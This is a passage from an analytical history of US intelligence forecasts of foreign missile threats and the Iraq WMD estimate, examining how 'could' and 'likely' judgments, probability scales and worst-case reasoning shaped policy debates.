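His description fits the 1995 estimate less well. It had also judged how soon India, Israel and Japan could build ICBMs, and what North Korea might achieve by 2010 if it moved unexpectedly fast. Senator Thad Cochran, the subcommittee's chairman, raised the more awkward example of Iran. In 1995 the agencies had ruled out an Iranian ICBM before 2010 because Iran was short of money and industry, but now they thought it could test one within a few years. Walpole answered that the 1995 estimate had not discussed when countries could develop these missiles. But it had done so for Iran, which it judged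 would need at least 15 years.

Spencer (1999), in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, quotes a line from the 1995 text that combines the two kinds of judgment by estimating the likelihood of a capability. The drafters wrote that North Korea was "unlikely to obtain the technological capability" for a longer-range operational ICBM, which leaves unclear whether the obstacle was engineering, money or a lack of interest. They had made both kinds of judgment in 1995, but often without separating them. The agencies made their claims clearer in 1999 by separating the two.

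Walpole also gave Cochran a better explanation for the change on Iran. He said that in 1995 nobody had considered that a country might copy a rocket like the Taepo Dong-1 and use it as an ICBM, and that the 1995 drafters had expected international export controls to achieve more than they had. On both points, the agencies had changed what they believed as well as how they described it.

### How the new milestone brought the threat forward

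Suppose that analysts expect a country to test its first ICBM in 2006 and deploy it in 2011. The ICBM threat begins in 2011 if they date it from deployment, but in 2006 if they date it from the first successful test and the first test succeeds. Changing the milestone can therefore move the threat five years earlier without any change in the country's program or in what the analysts know about it.

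The drafters acknowledged that their milestone gave dates "a few years earlier" than the old one. Joseph Cirincione, who directed the Carnegie Endowment's work on weapons proliferation, put the difference at five years, because earlier estimates had assumed about five years between a first test and deployment. In *Assessing the Ballistic Missile Threat*, his testimony at the same hearing, Cirincione (2000) also objected that the agencies now counted threats to all 50 states. By his figures, this cut the required missile range by some 5,000 km, the distance from Seattle to the far end of Alaska's Aleutian Islands. He believed that these two changes and the new "could standard" accounted for almost all of the difference between the 1999 estimate and earlier ones.

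Walpole denied that the agencies were taking advantage of the Aleutians. The classified version had graphs of how far each missile could carry different payloads, and the drafters had marked cities on them, including Miami, Seattle, Honolulu and Anchorage. Its readers could see which places each missile could reach, but the public had only the summary.

The dates for Iran allow a rough check of Cirincione's claim. In 1995 the drafters thought Iran could not have an ICBM until at least 2010 and that flight tests would take about five years, so they must have thought testing could not begin before about 2005. In 1999 the agencies said Iran could test an ICBM with a heavy payload between 2005 and 2010. The new milestone accounts for more or less the whole change in the forecast for a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon. It does not account for the forecast of a lighter ICBM within a few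 years, which came from the idea that Iran might copy the Taepo Dong-1.

It is harder to settle whether the new milestone was more realistic than the old one. Cirincione cited the Agni, an Indian missile programme that began in the mid-1980s. India tested the missile in 1994 and a longer-range version in April 1999, but had still not begun production by early 2000. A government may therefore wait years after a test to begin production, though India might have been able to fire an Agni in an emergency. Spencer cited Pakistan, which responded to the April 1999 test within days by testing two missiles of its own, based on Chinese and North Korean technology. Those tests show that borrowed designs can save a lot of preparation, but the missiles were much simpler than an ICBM.

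Senator Cochran asked Walpole whether North Korea needed to test the Taepo Dong-2 before deploying it. "Anybody can deploy whatever they want," Walpole said, but the question was how much confidence the country would have in the missile. When Senator Levin asked whether North Korea was likely to deploy an untested missile, Walpole called it "really unlikely", though he could imagine its leaders firing one if they were about to lose everything anyway.

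### Objections to the "could" judgments

Some of the agencies' own analysts disliked the new format, and the estimate includes their objection in its introduction. They thought that the prominence given to what countries "could" develop "gives more credence than is warranted to developments that may prove implausible". They were worried about the impression that a long series of true statements would leave and did not say that any of the "could" judgments was false, so Walpole could not answer them simply by showing that each statement was accurate.

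Cirincione's first reaction was fairly mild. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Ballistic Missile Threat Evolves* (1999), published the day after the estimate, he called it "sober" and "balanced" and said that its drafters had tried to weigh what could happen against what was most likely. He worried that other people would use the hypothetical dangers to speed up missile defence. Five months later he told the Senate that the "could" standard was the estimate's "deepest methodological flaw" and made it "very mushy". He said that when a senator asked whether Iran was likely to have an ICBM in five or ten years, the answer was only a range of opinions. He also thought "could" was ambiguous, because some readers take it to mean "remotely possible" and others take it to mean "will". Sherman Kent's colleagues had disagreed in much the same way about "a serious possibility".

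Walpole rejected the charge that the agencies had left out what was likely. He told the subcommittee that, the day after the estimate's release, he had read a newspaper quotation making this charge from someone at the Carnegie Endowment, whom he did not name. He telephoned the man and told him, "We have even got it in italics." The man admitted that he had not yet read the estimate. Walpole also said the agencies had learned from North Korea's third stage to work out unusual possibilities first and then judge how likely each one was.

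The analysts broadly agreed about what Iran could do but disagreed about what it was likely to do. Cirincione was right that the word "could" is easy to misread, but it did not cause this disagreement, and leaving out the "could" judgments would not have settled it. A single forecast would have hidden the disagreement, and Gates had blamed the agencies' worst past errors on forecasting a single outcome.

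Cirincione had a better argument about which possibilities the drafters considered. They had projected missile programmes "independent of significant political and economic changes". The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress about two years earlier that the North Korean regime was probably terminal, and Cirincione thought its collapse was "just as important" a possibility as a North Korean or Iranian ICBM. He also pointed out that Japan could build an ICBM very quickly but was missing from the estimate because nobody thought it would. The agencies had therefore already judged intentions when they decided which countries' capabilities to examine.

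Walpole answered that the drafters had taken into account politics and economics as they then stood. They had left out only major upheavals, such as the reunification of Korea, and could cover those in later annual reports if they happened. He doubted that anyone could foresee such changes, since nobody in the mid-1980s would have predicted how relations with Moscow or Baghdad would look by 1999. That is a good reason to leave upheavals out of a forecast of what is likely, but a weaker one for leaving them out of a list of what could happen, where an event only has to be possible. Cirincione wrongly forecast that North Korea's government would not survive another ten years, but his objection to a one-sided list did not depend on that forecast.

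William Graham, a member of the Rumsfeld Commission, complained that the drafters had put too much weight on intentions without asking how they might change. Spencer, writing for the Heritage Foundation, thought the estimate much better than the one from 1995 but still weaker than the Commission's report. He said, for example, that the drafters had not considered that North Korea might ship a missile to Iran or Pakistan and test it there. William Schneider, another former commissioner, disagreed with both. He told the subcommittee that the agencies had found the right balance and that their new method might be the estimate's most lasting contribution.

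Cirincione himself relied on a judgment about what was possible when it supported his case. The drafters had listed decoys, radar jammers and other countermeasures that North Korea, Iran and Iraq could have ready by the time they tested an ICBM. They did not say which were likely because, as Walpole explained, a country need not choose until it has seen the American defence. Cirincione called this one of the estimate's most important findings, since it suggested that a missile defence might not work. His point was reasonable, because anyone designing a defence has to consider how an enemy could defeat it. But supporters of missile defence could equally argue that they had to consider how an enemy could build a missile.

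### The order of the judgments

Thielmann thought the drafters had drawn more attention to what could happen than to what was likely. In the estimate's key points, the entries on North Korea, Iran and Iraq all begin with something the country "could" do. North Korea's begins with a converted Taepo Dong-1 that could carry a light payload to the United States. The drafters explained only in the later discussion that the third stage had failed in 1998 and that a re-entry vehicle would take up about two-thirds of the payload's weight. Thielmann reasonably complained that the opening made it sound as if North Korea almost had an ICBM already.

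Thielmann's example from the entry on Iraq is less fair. He quotes the drafters as writing that most analysts believed Iraq could test an ICBM with a lighter payload in a few years, but he omits the sentence's opening words, "Although less likely", and its closing condition that Iraq start development at once. He also writes that the drafters buried the analysts' disagreement over dates near the end, but it appears directly below the "could" judgments in the key points as well. The key points open with the projection of which countries would "most likely", "probably" and "possibly" pose a threat.

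The drafters had therefore disclosed much of what Thielmann said they had obscured. They could have answered the rest of his complaint, and much of the dissenting analysts' objection, by giving each country's likely date before its earliest possible one.

### Trucks, ships and aircraft

Levin thought people had paid too little attention to a different part of the estimate. Near its end, the summary listed six advantages of attacking the United States with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon without using a missile. Most such methods would be cheaper than an ICBM and easier to hide, so the attacker might escape retaliation. They would probably be more reliable and more accurate than a new ICBM, and better at spreading biological agents. They would also avoid a missile defence.

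The published summary gave these advantages without saying which kind of attack was more likely. In his testimony, Walpole told the senators that an attack on American territory with such a weapon would probably come by some means other than a missile, and most likely from a non-state group. Levin had him confirm that this meant trucks, ships and aircraft, then took him through the six advantages one at a time. Walpole explained that an attacker could test a device for spraying a biological weapon from the back of a pickup truck and be fairly sure it worked, whereas a country that seldom tested its missiles could not be that sure of a biological warhead. He agreed that a missile defence would not stop a truck, a ship or a plane, though it might stop some cruise missiles.

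This comparison matters a great deal for deciding how to spend money. Suppose an attack by truck or ship is five times as likely as one by missile, and either would do the same damage. Even a perfect missile defence would then remove only a sixth of the danger. It would remove less if attackers switched from missiles to other methods, as Schneider expected them to. Levin said the calculation also had to include any difference in damage. But the agencies had published no figures for the relative likelihood or the damage, so nobody could do the calculation from the estimate.

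Thompson objected that the government was not ignoring terrorism, since it was already spending about $10 billion on it. Schneider accepted Walpole's comparison only if it counted every would-be attacker, including the people behind some 300 crank calls a week about anthrax. If it covered only governments, he thought a missile was the more likely means in the near future. He argued that a government that tried to smuggle in a weapon ran a high risk of being caught, and that a long-range missile was a much more convincing threat. Cirincione thought a government would deter the United States just as well by announcing that it had hidden a nuclear weapon in Washington. When Schneider described a merchant ship firing a short-range missile at the coast, Cirincione asked why the crew would not sail into the harbour and set off the weapon there.

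Walpole thought that whether a government would choose a missile depended on what it wanted. One that hoped to avoid blame would not use a missile, because the United States would know where it came from. One that was about to fall would have no time to smuggle anything and might fire whatever it had. A government might also want an ICBM for prestige or bargaining without intending to use it. He thought North Korea had already gained a good deal from a failed satellite launch and an untested missile.

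Levin also asked Walpole to confirm that the "likely" judgments concerned developing and testing missiles, and that the agencies were not saying any of these countries was likely to use one. Walpole agreed. An analyst who thought Iran likely to test an ICBM before 2010 was not predicting that Iran would attack the United States. The agencies estimated when each country could test a missile and when it was likely to, but they did not estimate the odds that it would ever fire one at an American city.

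Missiles got most of the attention partly because the estimate gave dates and payloads for them, country by country, and none for trucks or ships. A date is easier to plan around than a list of advantages, and the Pentagon was already using one for North Korean and Iranian missiles. Congress had also asked for a report on missiles.

### The 2001 estimate

The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (December 2001) kept both kinds of judgment and explained them more fully. A "could" date now explicitly assumed that a country had decided to build a missile as fast as possible and had met no significant delays, which made clear that the date was the earliest the country could manage. The Commission's five-year figure rested on a similar condition. To reach the "likely" date, analysts allowed for technical problems, politics,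 money and what the country's government seemed to want.

The drafters also warned that countries were "much less likely" to test a missile by the "could" dates than by the "likely" ones. Walpole repeated the warning at a hearing in March 2002, printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *CIA National Intelligence Estimate of Foreign Missile Developments* (2003). The "could" dates were earlier, so a test by then could not have been more likely, and only the word "much" added information. The drafters gave no figure for it. Either a 5 percent or a 30 percent chance of a test by a "could" date would fit the description, and the two might justify very different amounts of spending.

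The new format made some of the differences easier to see. All the agencies agreed that Iran could attempt to launch an ICBM or a space launch vehicle around the middle of the decade but would likely take until the second half. One agency thought a successful test unlikely before 2015. All agreed that Iraq could test ICBM designs before 2015 if the United Nations lifted its restrictions within a few years, but most thought such a test unlikely even then. The drafters now often said how many agencies held a view, where in 1999 they had referred to "most analysts" or "some analysts".

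The drafters added a likelihood judgment, missing in 1999, about missiles fired from ships. They wrote that several countries could develop a way to launch missiles from ships or other platforms near the American coast, and that a few were likely to do so by 2015, more probably with cruise missiles than with ballistic ones.

Some of the judgments had also become more alarming. In 1999 the agencies judged that the United States would "probably" face an ICBM threat from Iran. They now listed Iran with North Korea among the countries from which it "most likely" would. Walpole told Cochran that the agencies had become more concerned about Iran's pursuit of an ICBM, but declined to say why in public. The agencies also now thought that a two-stage Taepo Dong-2 could carry a heavy payload up to 10,000 km, far enough to reach parts of the continental United States. Walpole attributed the longer range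 to North Korean improvements and a better understanding of the missile. The milestone had not changed in these cases, so the new judgments reflected what analysts believed about the two countries.

The December 2001 estimate also included the comparison that Walpole had made only in his testimony two years before. The drafters judged that an attack on American territory with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon was more likely to come by other means than by missile, this time without the word "probably". Yet even three months after the attacks of 11 September, the comparison appeared only in the body of the estimate. In the key judgments, the drafters again listed the advantages of attacking without a missile but did not say that such an attack was more likely. Walpole told the senators in 2002 that the agencies had to work on both dangers because neither was a "no likelihood" situation.

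## The Iraq war and the theory of reasoning from possibility

In October 2002, seven months after Walpole's hearing, the intelligence agencies issued an estimate on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Bush administration used its conclusions to argue for war, but almost all of the estimate's main judgments turned out to be wrong.

Greg Thielmann, who until September 2002 had run the State Department office that followed foreign weapons programmes, wrote in July 2003, while American troops were still searching Iraq and finding nothing, that the Rumsfeld Commission's success had taught the agencies to make their missile estimates more "worst case". He thought something similar had happened with Iraq: "If a capability could not be disproven, it was assumed to exist." He called this "faith-based analysis" and thought it characteristic of Rumsfeld in both cases. There is good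 evidence that analysts reasoned this way about parts of the Iraqi programme, but much less evidence that they learned to do so from the Commission.

### Statements of fact in the Iraq estimate

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), the summary at the front of the estimate, contained many judgments about what could happen. Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year if it got enough fissile material from abroad. Its drones could threaten the United States if someone brought them close enough. Saddam Hussein, if desperate enough, might decide to help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack. These judgments were alarming, but the searches after the invasion could hardly refute them because they were conditional.

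The claims that proved wrong were mostly about the present. The drafters wrote with high confidence that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They also wrote that Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents, and most agencies believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the war, a search team called the Iraq Survey Group found no sign of such rebuilding since 1991, no stocks of biological agent, no mobile factories and no substantial chemical stocks.

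President Bush appointed a panel, chaired by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, to find out what had gone wrong. It told him in 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as the Arms Control Association reported. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the panel's chapter on Iraq, blames poor collection, bad sources and careless analysis. Almost everything the agencies believed about the mobile factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up, and no rule about the word "could" would have exposed him.

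The estimate of Iraq's chemical stocks was a judgment about what was likely. The drafters wrote that Saddam had "probably" stocked at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500. They based this largely on Iraq's production capacity and on gaps in its accounts of what it had destroyed. The chief United Nations inspector, Hans Blix, had warned against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed. But at a press briefing in July 2003, published as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), Thielmann defended the chemical estimate as a reasonable guess from Saddam's past behaviour. He was more critical of how officials repeated such guesses. The agencies had said that Iraq probably retained a few Scud missiles, but in February 2003 the Director of Central Intelligence told Congress that it "retains" them.

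The same thing happened to the estimate itself. The secret version opened with the words "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opened with "Iraq has continued". The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later marked the wording that the public had not seen. In 1996 John McLaughlin had thought that the word "judge" might have changed how readers took the 1995 missile forecast. The secret 2002 estimate included the word, but the public version omitted it.

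### The aluminium tubes

The best evidence for Thielmann's charge comes from the nuclear part of the estimate. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought Iraq could adapt them for centrifuges but more probably wanted them for artillery rockets. All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA pointed this out to policymakers. According to the WMD Commission, that agreement led many analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

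The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, which CIA analysts called a cover story. The US Army's rocket specialists supported the analysts, saying the specifications were too exacting for rockets, but they had not looked up the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or the Italian one it was copied from. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

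Iraq could have used the tubes for either purpose, so the fact that one use was possible did not make it more likely than the other. The useful evidence was how well the tubes suited each purpose, but analysts set much of it aside because they were asking whether the tubes could work in centrifuges.

CIA nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Thielmann had alleged almost exactly this. He was not a neutral witness, since his old bureau had dissented on the tubes and been right, but the WMD Commission independently reached the same conclusion. It found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof and then read the absence of evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception.

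It also found a more direct cause than the Rumsfeld Commission. In November 1990 the agencies had seen no organised Iraqi bomb programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large programme much closer to success than almost anyone had expected. They had treated what they had not seen as if it did not exist, the mistake Rumsfeld later complained of, and by 2002 they were afraid of repeating it.

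Analysts of Iraq had their own version of the Commission's five-year estimate. In 1997 the agencies judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce fissile material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, and they said honestly that they could not tell whether the starting point "was in the past or future". By October 2002 most of them had decided that Iraq had started in about December 1998, when inspections ended. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Iraq "may be doing so", but refused to give a timetable for work that it did not see happening.

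In one respect, analysts had considered too few possibilities. They never seriously examined the idea that Saddam had destroyed his weapons and was being obstructive for other reasons. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that he had wanted both to escape sanctions and to look strong. The WMD Commission doubted that considering this idea would have changed analysts' minds, but thought it might have led them to question some of their sources. The commission recommended groups assigned to argue against the prevailing view, in either direction. It thought Team B had been flawed because that group argued only for a harder line.

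Some analysts had also deliberately leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. This is sensible when deciding whether to issue protective suits, but the drafters did not tell readers about it, so their precautionary assumptions looked like findings. The CIA had avoided this problem in a separate paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda by openly describing its approach as aggressive.

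### The argument for war

Rumsfeld himself linked the missile inquiry to Iraq. When a reporter suggested at a February 2002 press briefing that there was no evidence of a direct connection between Saddam's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, Rumsfeld replied with his remarks about "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". In *Known and Unknown*, he recalled first hearing a version of the phrase from William Graham when they served on the Commission. He thought the best strategists "try to imagine and consider the possible, even if it seems unlikely".

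Considering what is possible is good advice, but it does not settle what to do next. Bush went further in a speech in October 2002, saying that America "cannot wait for the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud, and that it had "every reason to assume the worst". He made this argument from possibility openly, while the agencies were supplying him with statements of fact. The argument and the statements supported each other, because a listener who doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme could still think it too dangerous to wait and see.

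The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments. Thielmann (2016), in *Assessing Threats*, disagreed, saying that the Director of Central Intelligence wanted to please the White House and that the vice president's many visits had affected the CIA's work. He also thought that Iraq was the first case in which the agencies had faced any consequences for overestimating a threat. Before then, an analyst who warned of every calamity could expect to be right about one of them and to hear little about the rest.

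### What Directive 203 requires

Congress responded in 2004 with a law under which reviewers would check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The National Intelligence University lists the Iraq estimate among those that used terms such as "high confidence" without explaining them. In 2007 the agencies adopted Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for all their analysis, which required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis.

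The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which now oversees the agencies, issued the 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*. This version assigns numbers to words for likelihood. Analysts must use one of two sets of these words, preferably without mixing them.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
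| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale is close to what Sherman Kent wanted half a century earlier, though his "probable" ran from 63 to 87 percent. It covers only 1 to 99 percent, so it cannot express the 1995 estimate's unqualified claim about what no country "will" do.

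The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. Someone can be highly confident, for example, that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The Iraq estimate had combined the two by placing "likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009" under the heading "moderate confidence."

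Other rules address complaints GAO made in 1996. Analysts must state the assumptions behind an argument and say what would follow if they were wrong. They must assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have large effects, and name the signs that would make an alternative seem more or less likely. They must also explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones.

"Could" and "possible" are not on the scale, but the directive does not ban them, so an analyst may still write that a country could have an ICBM within five years of deciding to develop one. But the directive also requires analysts to address how likely a development is, and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. A report that left out the odds, as the Rumsfeld Commission's did, would have trouble meeting that standard.

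The scale may not have changed ordinary work much. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them had used the directive's framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without looking up the ranges, and they delivered much of their best work by email or telephone.

### Two chances multiplied together

The relation between the two kinds of judgment can be written as a multiplication:

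chance of a threat by a date = chance of a decision in time × chance of success in time, given that decision

Suppose analysts want to know the chance that a country will have an ICBM ten years from now, and that building one takes at least five years. The government would then have to decide to build it within the first five years. The analysts put the chance of that at 0.3, and the chance that a programme begun by then succeeds in time at 0.5. The chance of a missile is therefore 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

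The country "could have an ICBM within five years of a decision" in all three cases below, in which only the government's intentions differ.

| Chance of a decision in time | Chance of success, given the decision | Chance of an ICBM in ten years | Directive 203's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Almost no chance |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Very unlikely |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Unlikely |

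The "could" sentence is only about the chance of success, and it establishes only that this chance is above zero after five years. In this example, even a government that will probably decide to build the missile has less than an even chance of having one by that date.

In 2003 Thielmann concluded that the Commission had been wrong about the hostile states' intentions, about their speed, or about both. He could not tell which from the absence of missiles. The chance of a missile is the chance that a state decides to build one multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, so a low value for either would explain the absence.

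The same gap appears in the Iraq estimate. It stated with high confidence that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of acquiring enough fissile material, but its key judgments gave no odds that Iraq would acquire any from abroad. Without those odds, a reader could not tell from the one-year figure how likely Iraq was to get a weapon that way.

A government can try to change the two chances by different means. Export controls mostly reduce the chance of success, while diplomacy and threats of retaliation mostly reduce the chance of a decision. Some measures may instead increase one of them. Thielmann argued in 2016 that strategic missile defences lead other countries to build more missiles, in which case a defence would raise the chance it was meant to guard against.

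### When a possibility is enough to justify action

Governments still have reason to consider what is merely possible, most clearly when a danger would leave too little time to respond. Suppose a defence takes six years to build, and the first reliable sign of a hostile missile programme comes two years before the missile is usable. A government that waits for that sign will be exposed for four years. To be protected from the start, it has to begin building before that sign appears.

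This was the best argument the Commission's findings offered to supporters of missile defence. It shows when a government must decide whether to build, but not that it should build. Waiting risks four years without protection, and whether that risk is tolerable depends on how likely it is. There are also cheaper ways to narrow the gap. If paying for design and testing in advance cut the remaining building time from six years to three, the gap would shrink to one year. Clinton's plan to develop a system first and decide on deployment later followed this logic, though its schedule was very optimistic.

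The other exception is a loss so large that even a small chance of it justifies the cost of prevention. Suppose a defence costs $30 billion, an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and the defence would stop the attack 60 percent of the time. The defence pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above:

30 ÷ (1,000 × 0.6) = 0.05

At a 15 percent chance of attack, the defence would prevent an expected $90 billion of damage, three times its cost. At a 1 percent chance it would prevent $6 billion, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. An attack is possible in both cases. The calculation must use the chance of an attack, which is lower than the chance that a country builds a missile, since the country may never fire it. The calculation also leaves out anything the defence might provoke, and it assumes that the attacker does not use a ship or a truck instead, the alternatives Senator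 Levin had raised.

A break-even point is useful even when analysts cannot give precise odds. If they can say only that the chance is between 1 and 20 percent, a break-even point of 5 percent leaves the decision open, and it is worth gathering more information. If the break-even point is 0.1 percent, the government should act despite the uncertainty.

The best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into a rule is the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind described in his 2006 book of that name. Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney stated it in November 2001, after learning that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. If there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

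He was right that a 1 percent chance can be enough to justify action. If a nuclear attack would cost $10 trillion, a government could reasonably spend up to $100 billion on a measure sure to remove a 1 percent chance of it. But treating the chance as a certainty would justify spending the whole $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. Applying the doctrine also requires someone to establish that the chance is 1 percent and not a thousandth of that, which takes the kind of analysis the doctrine seems to make unnecessary.

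### Ranking dangers

A government cannot afford to prepare for every possible danger. North Korea could build an ICBM, a cult could release anthrax, and a new strain of influenza could kill millions. Knowing that all three are possible is not enough for a budget official to decide which deserves the next billion dollars. The official also needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the money would prevent.

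Knowing what is possible also doesn't settle whether to act or wait. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, objected that imagining the worst outcome and acting as if it were certain covers "only half of the cost-benefit equation", because every decision has its own risks. According to the Iraq estimate, Saddam was for the time being stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably attempt them if he feared that an invasion was about to destroy his government. The second judgment was made with low confidence. Still, anyone who considered the worst Saddam might do if left alone should also have considered the worst he might do if attacked. Both were possible, so the choice between invading and waiting depended on how likely each was and how bad it would be.

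### The dispute over worst-case thinking

The sociologist Lee Clarke has made the fullest case for reasoning from possibility. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he objected to the usual view that worrying about improbable events is irrational, and proposed giving more weight to consequences. In an interview about the book, he said he wanted "possibilistic thinking" to balance probabilistic thinking. People who fly know that a crash is very unlikely, but they also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and he thought it reasonable to worry about both.

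Clarke's examples challenge the use of probability less than he suggests. He noted that people buy life insurance although they will probably not die today. But insurers set the price from death rates, and a sensible customer would refuse a policy that cost more than the risk was worth. He also cited Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, as a worst case that officials had failed to imagine. Yet he called it "predictable and predicted". The officials had ignored a forecast, so the example supports attention to likelihood at least as much as imagination.

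Clarke made a better argument in a later paper, *Possibilistic thinking*, where he wrote that large disasters are too few to give a meaningful statistical distribution. There is no record of poor countries firing ICBMs at the United States from which to calculate a frequency, so any probability is a judgment, and a precise figure may hide how little evidence supports it. Kent had declined to attach odds to the word "possible" for much the same reason. Clarke also wrote that attention to consequences should complement probability, not replace it. This version of his position is close to the break-even calculation, though he had more doubt about the numbers that go into it.

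Another sociologist, Frank Furedi, thought the change in outlook had gone too far. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, he argued that Western societies had lost confidence in their ability to know the future and had begun to equate what can go wrong with what is likely to go wrong. He noticed that Greenpeace, in a paper on the environment, and Rumsfeld, on Iraq, both insisted that absence of evidence was not evidence of absence, though they were opponents on most other subjects. He also compared European environmental policy with the American national security strategy of 2002, which held that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". Both used the language of caution, which in security policy led to the Iraq war.

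Furedi was right that a dangerous precaution can be reckless. He was less fair to the people he criticised, because missing evidence does sometimes mean very little, and saying so is not a rejection of evidence. One of his main examples was the millennium bug, a fault that experts expected to disrupt computers at the start of 2000. He described the frightening predictions at length, but companies and governments had repaired many systems before the date, so the lack of a disaster does not show that the fear was baseless.

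### Experiments on imagined scenarios

Furedi's claim that people slide from "can happen" to "likely to happen" is partly psychological, and experimenters have tested it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, both in 1983.

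An invasion and a suspension of relations together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because both events have to happen. Yet forecasters' average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the two together, more than three times as high. The added detail made the story more believable, though less probable, by giving forecasters a reason for the break in relations.

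Merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. Just before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to picture Jimmy Carter winning and others to picture Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease on campus and asked them to imagine catching it. Students given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to get it, but those who struggled to picture vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. Vivid scenarios may therefore make people overrate the dangers described and underrate those that are hard to picture.

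Other experiments concern people who know the odds and disregard them. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people tend to ignore how unlikely it is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes a study in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked how much people would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a $20 fine, the answers were $1 and $18. The odds affected people's answers much more when they stood to lose money than when they stood to feel pain.

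Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser found something similar with cancer. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) describes how they asked law students at Harvard and Chicago what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of the disease. Students who had read an emotional account of it would pay four times as much, according to Reason's *Fear Factor*. After a vivid description, raising the risk tenfold did not change what people would pay.

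These students did not overestimate the probability of cancer, since the experimenters had told them the odds. This suggests that Directive 203's percentages may not keep a frightened reader calm. Sunstein wanted institutions to restrain policies based on unfounded fears, but he also saw that governments could use the same tendency to draw attention to dangers that people wrongly ignore.

The Istanbul result is more relevant to the analysts themselves. Walpole's analysts worked out unusual possibilities as detailed, coherent scenarios before judging how likely they were. None of these experiments involved specialists with months of secret evidence, so the effect on a missile estimate may be smaller. But an agency could easily guard against it by asking some analysts to estimate the odds before they see the scenario.

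## How the missile forecasts turned out, 1998 to 2026

Every deadline the agencies set in the 1990s has now passed. North Korea flew its first ICBM in July 2017, nineteen years after the Commission reported. There is no public record of Iran ever flying one, and the 2003 invasion ended any hope Iraq still had of a long-range missile. This record gives some support to each of the 1995 estimate, the Commission's report and the 1999 estimate, and some to their critics.

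### What the three countries launched

After August 1998, North Korea flew no long-range rocket for almost eight years. It announced a freeze on such tests in late 1999 and later extended it until 2003. The Taepo Dong 2, which analysts had been expecting since the mid-1990s, first flew in July 2006 and failed about 40 seconds after launch. In April 2009 a three-stage version, which North Korea called the Unha, flew over Japan but did not put its satellite into orbit. Another Unha broke up soon after launch in April 2012. An Unha put a satellite into orbit that December, and North Korea put another into orbit in February 2016.

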